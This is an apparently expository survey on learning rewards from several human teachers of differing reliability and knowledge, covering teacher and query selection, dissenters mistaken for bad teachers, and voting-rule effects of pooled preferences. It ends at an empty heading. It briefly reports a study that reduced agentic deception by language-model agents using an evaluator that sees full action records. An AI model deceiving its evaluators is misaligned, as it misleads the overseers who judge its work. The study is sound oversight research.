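This only works if the learner records who gave each answer and what that teacher could see. Suppose it pools equal numbers of answers from both teachers and treats them as coming from one fully informed person. These answers favour the sink over the dishwasher 55% of the time and over the table 74% of the time, so the robot learns to pile dishes in the sink. With the table teacher alone, the sink and the dishwasher would have tied, so adding the second teacher makes this learner worse, even though that teacher's answers contain the missing information.

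Two teachers at the table could also separate the candidates if their beliefs differed, but a small error about those beliefs can mislead the learner. Suppose one teacher thinks a clear table means the dishwasher 50% of the time and the other thinks 55%. If the learner mistakes the 55% for 45%, it will infer that the dishwasher is worth 1 and the sink 3, which reverses the true order. A small error about either teacher's beliefs matters less when the two teachers' beliefs differ a lot.

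### What choosing queries cannot reveal

With only the table teacher available, the robot can ask about three pairs of outcomes. When it asks the teacher to compare the dishwasher with the sink, the teacher sees two identical clear tables and answers at random. The other two pairs both compare a clear table with a dirty one. The robot therefore cannot identify the right place for the dishes, whichever queries it selects and in whatever order. The same holds for the model in general, because the ambiguity result already assumes unlimited answers to every possible comparison. Active selection can only reduce the number of queries the robot needs to learn as much as the feedback allows.

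It can also waste queries on the hidden difference. Suppose the learner accounts for the teacher's beliefs, and its ensemble contains one reward model with the true returns and another with the rival ones. The two models disagree strongly about the dishwasher and the sink. A rule that selects for disagreement about rewards, like the one in the Delft experiment, would keep choosing that pair, even though the teacher is equally likely to give either answer. Comparing the models' predictions of the teacher's answer instead would avoid this, because both models predict 50%.

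Query selection can help when the teacher misses something in one example but would notice it in another. Lang and Forré describe a teacher who judges four pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. The teacher's answers then contain no information about how bad such flaws are, so a reward function that favours them fits the data. Adding one piece of code in which the teacher does notice a flaw lets the learner infer how bad they are, provided it knows which flaws the teacher noticed. If the teacher would never notice such a flaw, someone has to change what the teacher can see. Lang and colleagues suggest combining partial observations with some full ones, which are harder to provide, or letting teachers question the agent about what happened.

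### Experiments with evaluators who know different things

Recent experiments have combined evaluators with different knowledge, but most measure how accurate the judgements are and do not train an agent on them. In the experiment closest to the model's setting, Li, Liu and colleagues (*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, 2026) trained language model agents with an additional evaluator that reads the full record of the agents' actions. Their method reduced deception 26% more effectively than the strongest alternative.

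Specialists can be useful even when none of them can answer the whole question. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, assign each option in a multiple-choice question to one specialist, for example a cardiologist for heart disease. They pick a specialist at random, who says only whether the answer lies in that field. Most replies rule out one wrong option. With K options, an AI system that errs will pick the rejected option once in K − 1 times on average, so

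accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of the system's answers that match a rejected option)

If there are four options and 10% of the system's answers match a rejected option, its accuracy is 70%. On a set of medical abstracts, the method estimated an accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from ordinary labels. But rejections contain less information than correct answers. For a system that is right 80% of the time on four options, an equally precise estimate takes 3.5 times as many rejections as correct answers. For one that is right 20% of the time on 16 options, it takes 71 times as many. The method works because it records which specialist answered, which is also necessary in the dishes example. But Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' replies from known correct answers, so they did not test what happens when real experts make mistakes or their fields overlap.

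Real people and AI systems also make different mistakes, but making use of this is harder. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had both check 1,918 factual statements. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the majority of human raters on 80.6%. On the 280 statements where the AI was least confident, the humans were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human answers only for those statements raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, though this gain may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same statements. Showing the raters the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, but the evidence stopped helping as the raters gained practice.

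Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, did not find a similar gain across a wider range of tasks. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans, deceptive answers and cultural facts. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and the AI on 65.3%. The committees were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 78.0%. The rules the researchers tested did 0.3 points worse on average than using whichever source was better. A rule based on confidence works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, and here confidence was a weak signal of error. For one of the two models, a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one only about 73% of the time.

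Errors by people and AI models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two AI models, so pairing a person with a model did add variety. By the formula for effectively independent votes, a person and a model count as about 1.4 votes, and the two models as about 1.25. But giving people an AI assistant appeared to reduce this advantage. On items that one of the models got wrong, unassisted committees were right 36.7% of the time, while committees that saw suggested answers from an assistant built on the same model were right 20.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish cause, but the pattern suggests that people who see an AI's suggestions start to share its mistakes.

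## Choosing which teacher to ask

A learner with several teachers can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. The most reliable teacher is the right choice when the learner only needs to know which of two options is better. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) showed that a less reliable teacher can be more useful when the learner also needs to know how much better that option is.

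### How mistakes measure a difference

Suppose option A is better than option B by either 1 point or 3, and the learner wants to find out which. A teacher who never errs always picks A either way, so their answers don't reveal the gap. A teacher with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% if it is 3, so the learner can estimate the gap from how often this teacher errs.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one answer gives about the size of a gap is

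β²·P(1 − P)

where P is the chance that the teacher picks the better option. A higher β makes the answers more sensitive to the gap, but it also makes mistakes rarer, and a teacher who hardly ever errs gives the learner nothing to count. The product is largest when β times the gap is about 2.4, which describes a teacher who gets the pair right 92% of the time. The table shows roughly how many answers the learner needs to estimate the gap with a standard error of half a point.

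| Teacher | Right when the gap is 1 | Answers needed | Right when the gap is 3 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01 | 50.2% | 160,000 | 50.7% | 160,000 |
| β = 0.8 | 69% | 29 | 92% | 82 |
| β = 1 | 73% | 20 | 95% | 89 |
| β = 2.4 | 92% | 9 | 99.9% | 930 |
| β = 5 | 99.3% | 24 | almost 100% | 520,000 |
| Never wrong | 100% | no number is enough | 100% | no number is enough |

When the true gap is 3, a learner measuring it needs more than ten times as many answers from the teacher best suited to a gap of 1 as from the teacher best suited to a gap of 3. If the learner does not yet know which option is better, it can find out from a single answer by the perfect teacher. With the β = 1 teacher and a gap of 1, the majority of five answers is right only 88% of the time.

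Barnett and colleagues turn this into a selection rule. The learner holds a probability distribution over possible reward functions. For each teacher, it works out how its beliefs would change after either answer and weights the two outcomes by their probability. It then asks the teacher whose answer gives the smallest expected error. The researchers prove that the beliefs converge on the true reward as long as the learner keeps asking teachers whose β is finite and above zero. They also warn against a common active learning rule, which favours the answers that rule out the most possibilities. A more rational teacher's answers always rule out more, but they do not always make the learner's beliefs more accurate.

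They tested the rule on a simulated task of learning restaurant preferences based on cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant caters for vegans. The 21 teachers had β values spaced evenly from 0 to 4. In each of 100 rounds, the system drew two restaurants at random and chose a teacher to compare them. Over 100 repetitions with different true preferences, the rule produced more accurate beliefs than always asking the most rational teacher, always asking the one with β = 1 or picking a teacher at random. It first chose teachers with high β, which established which features were good or bad, and moved to teachers with lower β as it learned.

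The size of the advantage depends on how much the options differ in value. Two random restaurants in this simulation often differ by 20 points or more, and even a teacher with β = 1 almost never errs on such a pair. The most rational teachers were therefore all close to perfect, and their answers showed almost nothing except which restaurant was better. If the options were closer in value, good teachers would still make some informative mistakes.

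The method also requires the learner to know each teacher's β, since the answers depend only on β times the gap. Pooling different teachers' answers can completely hide the size of the gap. Suppose half the answers come from a perfect teacher and half from one who guesses. Then 75% of the pooled answers will favor the better option, whatever the size of the gap, and a learner that assumes a single teacher with β = 1 will conclude that every gap is 1.1.

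### Acting or asking

Barnett and colleagues' learner only learns, but most systems also have other work to do, and every question takes time away from it. To study the choice between asking and working, Freedman and colleagues devised the Hidden Utility Bandit. It is based on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler normally sees the winnings, but in this version they are hidden.

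A Hidden Utility Bandit has a set of items, each with a utility, and a set of arms, each of which produces items with fixed probabilities. It also has a set of teachers, each with a β and a price per question. At every step, the agent either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees which item comes out and receives the item's utility, but isn't shown the amount. If it asks a teacher, it pays the price, and the teacher compares two items drawn at random. The agent knows the β values and prices from the start, but has to learn the utilities and the arms' probabilities. It tries to maximize its total utility, with later steps counting for slightly less.

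In the main example, a system recommends AI conferences to a doctoral student. The items are three kinds of paper, which the student finds relevant to different degrees: applications score 8, benchmarks 5 and theory 1. The arms are three conferences, each with a different mix of these papers.

| Conference | Application papers | Benchmark papers | Theory papers | Average relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
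| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 |

Three professors act as teachers. Professor 1 answers at random (β = 0), Professor 2 answers almost at random (β = 0.01), and Professor 3 is almost never wrong (β = 50). They charge nothing, so the only downside of asking a question is that the system can't make a recommendation in that step.

The loss from asking is small compared with the value of a better choice. The agent values each step at 99% of the one before, so always recommending ICML is worth 560 and always recommending ICLR is worth 660. An agent that currently favours ICML gives up 5.6 by asking. Asking is worthwhile if the answer has more than about a 6% chance of correctly switching the agent to ICLR.

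The example also shows why the size of a gap can matter. If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, ICLR would average 5.0 and ICML 5.2, so ICML would be the better recommendation. The three kinds of paper have the same order in both cases, so Professor 3 would give the same answers. Freedman and colleagues point out that the noisier Professor 2 can, in principle, sometimes be more informative for this reason. But Professor 2 prefers applications to benchmarks 50.7% of the time in one case and 50.2% in the other, so telling the two cases apart would take about 40,000 of Professor 2's answers, compared with about twenty from a professor with β = 1.

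### Planning when to ask

Freedman and colleagues call their solution Active Teacher Selection (ATS). The agent keeps a probability for every combination of utilities and arm probabilities on a coarse grid, and updates these probabilities after each item it sees and each answer it gets. To choose its next step, it samples combinations according to these probabilities and simulates a tree of actions and observations that might follow from pulling each arm or asking each teacher. At the end of each branch, it estimates the remaining value by assuming it will keep pulling the arm that then looks best. The agent can therefore ask a question because the answer will be useful many steps later, whereas Barnett and colleagues' rule is based on looking only one answer ahead.

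They compared ATS with agents that follow a fixed schedule, as most RLHF projects do. These "naive" agents spent 50, 100 or 200 steps mixing random recommendations with questions, estimated the utilities once, and then recommended the conference with the best estimate for the rest of the run. Two other agents chose at random, one from all the actions and one from only the conferences. They ran each method 25 times on each of 20 versions of the problem, with 1,000 steps per run.

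ATS earned the highest average reward and ended with the most accurate estimates of relevance. It asked fewer questions than the naive agents at first but kept asking occasionally throughout. The naive agents that explored for 100 and 200 steps found the best conference about as often as ATS, but earned less reward, mainly because they explored for longer.

The accuracy comparison is less fair than the reward comparison. The naive agents estimated relevance using only answers from Professor 2, who identifies the better paper just 52% of the time even when the gap is 7. ATS could also ask Professor 3, so its more accurate estimates could come largely from having a better teacher. An agent that asked Professor 3 on a fixed schedule would have been a harder baseline to beat.

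A separate comparison tests the choice of teacher more directly. Freedman and colleagues let ATS decide when to ask, but a professor picked at random replied, as in an ordinary RLHF project. This version earned less, pulled the three arms about equally often and usually failed to identify the best conference. On a pair with a gap of 7, a randomly chosen professor is right 67% of the time. If the agent does not know who replied, each answer is only about 12% as informative as a perfect one, by the usual calculation for flipped labels. This is strong evidence for choosing teachers when one is excellent and the others are almost useless, but the gain would be smaller if the teachers were closer in quality.

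When the researchers made the professors charge for their answers, ATS asked fewer questions without anyone having to set a new schedule. It also took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

### Medical tests as teachers

Freedman and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines. The arms are Vaccine A, Vaccine B and no vaccine, the items are a patient's visible symptoms, and the teachers are three kinds of test. The researchers estimated the tests' prices and accuracy from published data but made up how often each vaccine leads to each symptom.

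| Test | β | Price | Right on the closest pair (cough against fever) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | $1.20 | 71% |
| Antigen test | 1.32 | $42 | 96% |
| RT-PCR test | 2.54 | $62 | 99.8% |

ATS identified Vaccine A as the best with few tests. The naive agents did too, but spent far more on testing. An agent that picked arms at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more than ATS, although it never learned which vaccine worked best.

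Freedman and colleagues suggest that the random agent came out ahead because it avoided the cost of tests, but the prices alone cannot explain its lead. Scaled to the units of the simulation, the most expensive test costs 0.31, while an average patient is worth 7.5 with Vaccine A and 6.1 with a randomly chosen arm. If later steps lost value at the same rate as in the conference task, always giving Vaccine A would be worth 750 and choosing at random 608. Buying the most expensive test at every step would cost only 31. ATS must have lost most of its advantage by testing in steps when it could have treated someone, or by taking a long time to settle on Vaccine A. Testing helps only if the information is worth more than the treatment it displaces, and in this trial the benefit came too late to count for much. In a real trial, the knowledge would have value of its own, because other patients benefit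 from it after the trial ends.

The tests' β values had to come from data, and Freedman and colleagues give a general method for estimating them. When all the teachers judge the same pair, each teacher's log-odds of picking the better item equal that teacher's β times the gap between the items. If two teachers pick it 73% and 88% of the time, their log-odds are about 1 and 2, so the second teacher's β is twice the first's, whatever the gap is. In a simulation with true β values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061 after 1,000 random steps, which is a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to distinguish a careful teacher from one who guesses, but not β = 0.01 from β = 0.2.

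ATS only works on small problems, because it maintains a probability distribution over a table of possible utilities. Freedman and colleagues suggest using ensembles or other approximations for neural network reward models, but have not tried them.

### Choosing the prompt and the teacher together

Barnett and Freedman's learners choose the teacher but pick the question at random. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the teacher and the question together, and let each teacher's β vary by topic.

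Their reward model is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from the text, and the learner has to estimate the weights. At any point, the plausible values of the weights form an ellipsoid around the best estimate. D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of experiments, picks the observations that should shrink the volume of this ellipsoid the most. For a teacher with reliability β and two answers whose features differ by z, the learner calculates

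β²·P(1 − P)·zᵀH⁻¹z

where H summarises the information collected so far. The first part, β²·P(1 − P), is the value of this teacher's answer for measuring a gap. The rest is larger when the two answers differ in ways that the learner still knows little about. The learner asks for the combination with the highest score, updates the weights and repeats. In practice, it picks 50 or 100 combinations at a time, which reduced the computing time of one simulation from about 1,000 seconds to under 30.

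Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of answers grows, this method gives an ellipsoid no larger than the one from choosing only the prompts or only the teachers. They also prove that the most rational teacher is not always the most informative, and from this they suggest that people other than lawyers and judges should help compare answers about law. The proof does not support that advice, because in their model a non-lawyer differs from a lawyer only in making more mistakes, and a lawyer who made as many mistakes would be just as informative. Non-lawyers may notice things that lawyers miss, but β does not represent that difference.

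The researchers ran a simulation with 20 teachers, five types of prompt and a budget of 1,000 answers. They then used PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of language model answers that records who gave each rating. They sorted the raters into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics, and let each method select 5,000 of the comparisons. The table compares choosing both the teacher and the prompt, only one of them, or neither. The simulation column gives the average distance between the estimated and true weights, so lower is better. The next column shows how often the PRISM-trained reward model picked the better answer in the easy part of AlpacaEval, a set of test questions. The last two columns give the average human rating, out of 100, of the answers the reward model chose from the two to four that PRISM contains for each prompt.

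| What the learner chooses | Simulation error | AlpacaEval, easy | Rating, batches of 50 | Rating, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and teachers | 1.25 | 90.6% | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Prompts only | 1.48 | 81.9% | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Teachers only | 2.16 | 83.1% | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither | 3.30 | 79.0% | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both was best throughout, but the gains varied. It raised accuracy on the AlpacaEval questions by more than 11 points over random selection. It improved the ratings of the chosen answers by only 1.0 and 0.5 points. On coding questions, most of the gains were between 1 and 5 points. The differences in rating were statistically significant over 20 trials, but the trials were random splits of the same data and overlapped heavily, which makes such tests too optimistic.

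In the simulation, choosing the prompts brought most of the improvement. With human ratings, however, choosing only the prompts led to slightly worse answers than choosing neither prompts nor teachers, and choosing only the teachers did better than choosing only the prompts in both columns. The results probably differ because the simulated teachers fit the model exactly and real people do not. A learner that picks difficult prompts but picks teachers at random may collect more answers that its model cannot explain.

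The simulation's absolute errors were also large. The vector of true weights has length 1.12, so a learner that set every weight to zero would have had an error of 1.12, slightly less than the best method's. The ranking of the methods is informative, but a thousand answers were not enough to estimate the weights accurately in this set-up.

Liu and colleagues report that a wider range of reliability among the teachers led to better policies, and argue that variety gives the learner more to choose from. Their three pools had β values spread evenly from 0 to 1, 0 to 2 and 0 to 3, so the average β also rose with the range, from 0.5 to 1.5. Better teachers could therefore explain the result without any benefit from variety. A fair test would vary the range while holding the average fixed.

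The method's performance changed little when the researchers added random errors of up to 3 to β values between 0 and 2. These errors only raised the values, however, so the test did not include a good teacher whom the learner mistakes for a bad one. It is also unclear how well the formula works when the whole reward model is a neural network, because it then relies on a local approximation. Liu and colleagues note in their later survey that researchers have not fully studied the quality of this approximation.

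### Learning who is reliable along the way

Freedman's and Liu's methods start with estimates of reliability. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) lets the agent estimate reliability while it learns. Trainers judge single actions, and the agent also receives reward from its environment. In a small version of the game Pac-Man, eight simulated trainers, whose accuracy ranged from 20% to 90%, commented on a fifth of the actions. The agent's estimates converged on each trainer's true accuracy. Agents that assumed a fixed reliability of 80% did badly when the assumption was wrong.

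Erskine and colleagues added active queries to this approach. Approval from a trainer who is right with probability C multiplies the odds that an action is the best one by C/(1 − C). For their four trainers, who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, the multipliers are 9, 4, 1.5 and 0.43. Disapproval divides the odds by the same number, so disapproval from the worst trainer raises them. If the best trainer approves an action and the other three disapprove, the odds rise by a factor of 3.5, although a majority vote would reject the action.

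The agent finds these multipliers by alternating between two estimates. It works out which actions are probably best, given its current estimate of each trainer's reliability and its own experience of reward. Then it re-estimates each trainer's reliability from how often that trainer agreed with those conclusions, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. An agent that knew a trainer was right 80% of the time did better than one that had to estimate the trainer's reliability.

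After each episode, the agent asks about the actions whose merit is most uncertain. Ordinary entropy is highest for an action with a 50% chance of being the best, but an agent that knows nothing about four actions gives each a 25% chance. Erskine and colleagues therefore rescale entropy so that it peaks at a probability of one divided by the number of actions.

They ran 50 trials in each of their grid games and measured the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns faster. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a frozen surface without falling through holes. They used an open version of the game and three with increasingly restrictive gates.

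| Task | No feedback | Random queries | Active queries | Gain from active queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 547 | 632 | 661 | 5% |
| Taxi | 201 | 209 | 210 | 0.3% |
| Frozen Lake, open | 0 | 32.9 | 34.8 | 6% |
| Frozen Lake, gates 1 | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 | 1% |
| Frozen Lake, gates 2 | 0 | 31.4 | 35.1 | 12% |
| Frozen Lake, gates 3 | 0 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 38% |

Having feedback at all made far more difference than choosing the queries. Active selection gave a substantial advantage only on the two most restrictive maps. Erskine and colleagues suggest that when many routes lead to the goal, several actions are equally good, so the agent's uncertainty about them is harmless. On a map with one narrow gate, a few decisions matter, and uncertainty is a better guide to them. Most of the gain in the insulin task also came from having feedback at all. Even random queries raised the virtual patients'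 time in the healthy range by 13 to 24 percentage points.

These results all come from a simple learning method that stores a value for every combination of situation and action, so they do not extend directly to robots or language models. An even more important limitation is that the agent also receives a reward from the environment. This reward gives it evidence about the right action that does not come from any teacher, so it can discover that a teacher is usually wrong. In RLHF, the teachers' answers are the only evidence, and a learner can judge each teacher only by comparison with the others.

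### A dissenter looks like a bad teacher

Every method in this section assumes that the teachers share one true reward and differ only in how reliably they report it. Freedman and colleagues state this assumption, and Barnett and colleagues list teachers with different rewards as future work. When teachers do have different rewards, estimating their reliability can do harm that simply pooling their feedback would not.

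Suppose 80% of the teachers in a pool hold one view and 20% hold another. Everyone is careful and answers according to their own view 90% of the time. The two groups want opposite answers to 30% of the questions and the same answer to the rest. A learner that fits one reward to all the answers will mostly follow the majority, so it will estimate that majority members are right 90% of the time and minority members 66% of the time. In a scheme like Erskine and colleagues', a minority member's answer then gets less than a third of the weight of a majority member's, even on questions where the groups agree.

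If the groups differ on 60% of the questions, the minority's apparent reliability falls to 42%. The learner therefore treats these teachers as wrong more often than right and reverses their answers. Yamagata and colleagues found this useful with trainers who are usually wrong, but if a person has different values, the learner would count each of their answers as evidence for the opposite.

Estimating reliability separately for each topic limits the damage to the contested topics but makes it worse there. The minority would agree with the majority on only 10% of those questions. Liu and colleagues do not allow β to be negative, so the closest fit for the minority is 0, the value for a teacher who guesses. Asking a teacher with β = 0 always scores zero, so the learner stops asking the minority about the contested topics and collects no more answers that could correct the estimate. Random selection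 would at least keep the minority's answers in the data for later examination. The β values that Liu and colleagues fitted to PRISM are ambiguous in this way, because a low value for one group could mean careless ratings or different tastes.

Disagreement among teachers also makes their mistakes a less reliable measure of how much better one option is than another. On a contested question in the example, 74% of all answers favour the majority's choice. A learner that treats the other 26% as errors by a teacher with β = 1 will infer that the majority's option is better by about 1 point. In fact, the majority thinks it is better by 2.2 and the minority thinks it is worse by 2.2, so nobody in the pool holds the moderate opinion the learner inferred.

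In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) used simulated annotators to demonstrate the general problem. They split 150 annotators into a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, gave each annotator their own rate of careless answers, and varied how often the two groups truly disagreed. Five annotators labelled each of 500 items. Standard methods for estimating reliability continued to recover the majority's labels, but lost more of the minority's as disagreement became more common. Reliability estimates from one such method, MACE, had a correlation of 0.58 with the annotators' true carefulness. A version that was given each annotator's group, and allowed each group its own correct answers, reached 0.81. Ivey and colleagues warn that a project manager using the standard methods could mistake careful annotators who disagree for poor ones.

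The way real annotators behave makes it harder to tell careless people from those with unusual opinions. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) tested three common reliability scores on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had flagged people who were not doing the job properly. In one, 123 people rated whether conversations were harmful, and 19 of them were flagged. In the other, 207 people answered a survey about their work, and 40 were flagged. Filtering by these scores often removed people with unusual opinions and kept people who were not trying. Most of the flagged people gave answers similar to everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of clicking at random. Someone who always gives the most popular answer agrees with the majority fairly often, so they look more reliable than a thoughtful dissenter. Removing more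 than about 5% of the annotators moved the average label further from the average among people who had answered properly.

These two studies concern labels for single items, not comparisons that train an agent, but the methods infer reliability from agreement in the same way. In reward learning, Zhou and Biyik's query selection method worked well with a simulated teacher, but when they tried it and several alternatives on comparisons from a real crowd, none of the resulting reward models predicted the crowd's answers well. Active queries also did no better than random ones. All the methods assumed a single annotator, so differences in values between annotators may have contributed, as may carelessness.

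Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that the system might then rarely ask some groups. They suggest checking the estimates for such patterns and setting rules for how many queries each group receives. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes methods that choose annotators to represent a range of views as well as for their accuracy. Yamagata and colleagues add that a low reliability score can be a sign that the reward function is wrong, so someone should investigate before replacing the trainer.

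Quotas ensure that the learner asks the minority, but they do not change how it interprets the answers. If it still fits a single reward and measures reliability by agreement with that reward, it will discount or reverse the additional answers as it did the earlier ones.

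## When teachers disagree about what is good

A project can collect 2,000 comparisons from ten people or from a hundred. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that collecting the same number of comparisons from more people made a standard reward model worse.

Yuan and colleagues used comparisons from *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform on which crowd workers had judged recorded clips of three simulated robots (a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper). They drew the same number of comparisons from 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators and trained reward models on them. Each reward model scored every step in a fixed collection of recordings, and a policy learned from the scored recordings without acting in the environment. They ran every condition with five seeds and evaluated the policies with the benchmark's own reward, scaled so that random behaviour earns 0 and an expert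 earns 100.

| Reward model | How it works | Score with 100 annotators | Effect of a larger pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Scores each step separately | 60.7 | Lower scores |
| RIME-offline | Scores each step separately and filters out suspicious labels | 67.3 | Lower scores |
| PrefMMT | A transformer that scores each step in the light of earlier ones | 77.4 | Steepest fall |
| PrefMoE | The same transformer with a mixture of four "experts" | 84.3 | Almost no change |

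The scores for the smaller pools appear only in a plot, but the size of the fall is easy to estimate. With 10 annotators the two transformers scored about the same, and the mixture hardly changed after that, so the single transformer must have lost roughly 7 points. (The two averages in the table differ by 6.9 points, but the six task scores behind them imply a gap of 6.1.)

None of the four models benefited noticeably from a wider pool of annotators. A benefit was unlikely because the scoring counted only the benchmark's reward, so an annotator's preference for a slower, smoother gait was treated as error. The result for ten annotators also depends on which ten they were. If all five seeds used the same ten, the spread between runs does not include that uncertainty.

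### What the mixture does

PrefMoE processes the robot's states and actions as two sequences. Four networks, the experts, each combine the sequences in their own way and produce a score for the clip. Another small network, the router, computes a weight for each expert from a summary of the clip. The final score is the weighted average

ρ(σ) = Σ g_k(σ)·ρ_k(σ)

where σ is the clip, ρ_k is the score from expert k and g_k is its weight. The weights add up to 1. Training includes a penalty for using the experts unevenly, without which one expert took over within 1,000 passes through the data. With a single expert, PrefMoE is identical to PrefMMT. A second expert raised the average score by 4.2 points, and two more added another 2.7.

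Yuan and colleagues believe that the experts specialise in different annotators' criteria. On the hopper, for example, one expert appeared to give higher scores for a stable gait and another for forward progress. But the router has no information about who is judging, so the experts can only apply different criteria to different kinds of clip. Each clip gets the same score for every annotator, so if half of them prefer clip A and half prefer clip B, the best possible prediction is an even split.

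A second experiment also suggests that representing different viewpoints does not fully explain PrefMoE's advantage. Yuan and colleagues kept the same 100 annotators and flipped an extra 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. PrefMoE lost about 3.4 points for every extra 10%, and PrefMMT lost 6.8. Random flips don't reflect any annotator's view, so the mixture must have had some other advantage. Perhaps averaging four experts makes the reward model less likely to memorise wrong labels.

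The noise filter RIME lost only 2.5 points for every extra 10% of labels flipped. With 30% flipped, it scored 59.8, ahead of the single transformer's 57.0. It helped much less as the pool of teachers grew. This is some evidence that a larger pool does more than add independent errors, the kind RIME can detect.

On five robot-arm tasks with labels from only ten annotators, the mixture scored an average of 1.2 points higher than the single transformer, but it did worse on two of the tasks. Yuan and colleagues suggest that annotators agree about simple movements such as closing a window, so the experts have nothing to specialise in. They say the mixture scored slightly lower on a maze task for the same reason, but their table shows it scoring higher, 65.1 to 60.4.

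### One reward model as a voting rule

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as differences between the annotators. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on answers affected by hidden context ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of winning a comparison with another option.

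The proof assumes unlimited answers, equal numbers of queries about every pair, and a reward model that can give each option any score. Training then adjusts the scores until each option's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. Options with higher scores have more predicted wins, so ranking the options by score also ranks them by actual wins. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same holds for DPO. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the training loss as a "hidden ballot box", because pooling labels applies a voting rule even if nobody intended to choose one.

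To illustrate this rule's effect, suppose 60% of teachers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Every teacher gives feedback that matches their ranking. The table shows how often each answer beats the others.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

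When the learner asks about all pairs equally often, B comes first. The fitted reward model predicts that 58% of teachers would choose B over A, although only 40% do. This may still be reasonable, since B is everyone's first or second choice and 40% of teachers rank A last. But A would have won if the learner had left out C and asked only about A and B.

The rule also gives teachers a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and their favourite, A, would win.

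### How query selection can change the winner

Now suppose the learner in this example chooses its own queries. Everyone prefers B to C, so after a few comparisons the learner can predict the result, and an active selector skips the pair as uninformative. The remaining comparisons show A beating both B and C by 60% to 40%, so the reward model puts A about 0.4 points above both. Although no teacher has made a mistake or changed their mind, A now comes first, and 40% of the teachers get the answer they like least.

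A can overtake B even if the selector still queries the unanimous pair. If the selector divides the other queries equally between the two contested pairs, A overtakes B once the unanimous pair gets less than a seventh of all queries, instead of the third it would get if all pairs were queried equally. The learner can correct for this by giving more weight to answers about rarely selected pairs, but only if it has collected some answers about each pair.

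Shirali and colleagues investigated how often rankings of real opinions depend on the mix of comparisons. From Pew Research Center surveys, they estimated how much different groups of respondents favoured each possible answer to 1,519 questions. They then calculated the Borda rankings for different mixes. Changing the mix altered the ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and changed the top answer for 136. For half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the ranking. Most rankings did not change, and the study did not test trained models, but it shows that the effect can occur with real survey data.

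In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how bad the result can get. Each person in their model follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities, which lie between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. If β is 5 and the policy can move any distance from the reference model, RLHF always achieves at least 16% of the best average.

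When that distance is limited, the worst case gets exponentially worse as β grows, and it may be unbounded if the two options in a pair are not sampled independently. The unbounded case is relevant to active selection, which chooses both options together, although a worst case is weak evidence about typical losses. Gölz and colleagues raise a similar concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models with a Bradley-Terry fit and samples new and highly ranked models more often.

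Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that no rival policy beats in more than half of comparisons. At β = 5, it achieves at least 39% of the best average utility, no matter how the project samples its pairs. In the example, Nash learning picks A whether or not the selector includes the unanimous pair, because A beats each rival by 60% to 40%. The 40% who like A least are poorly served in both cases.

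### What anonymous comparisons leave out

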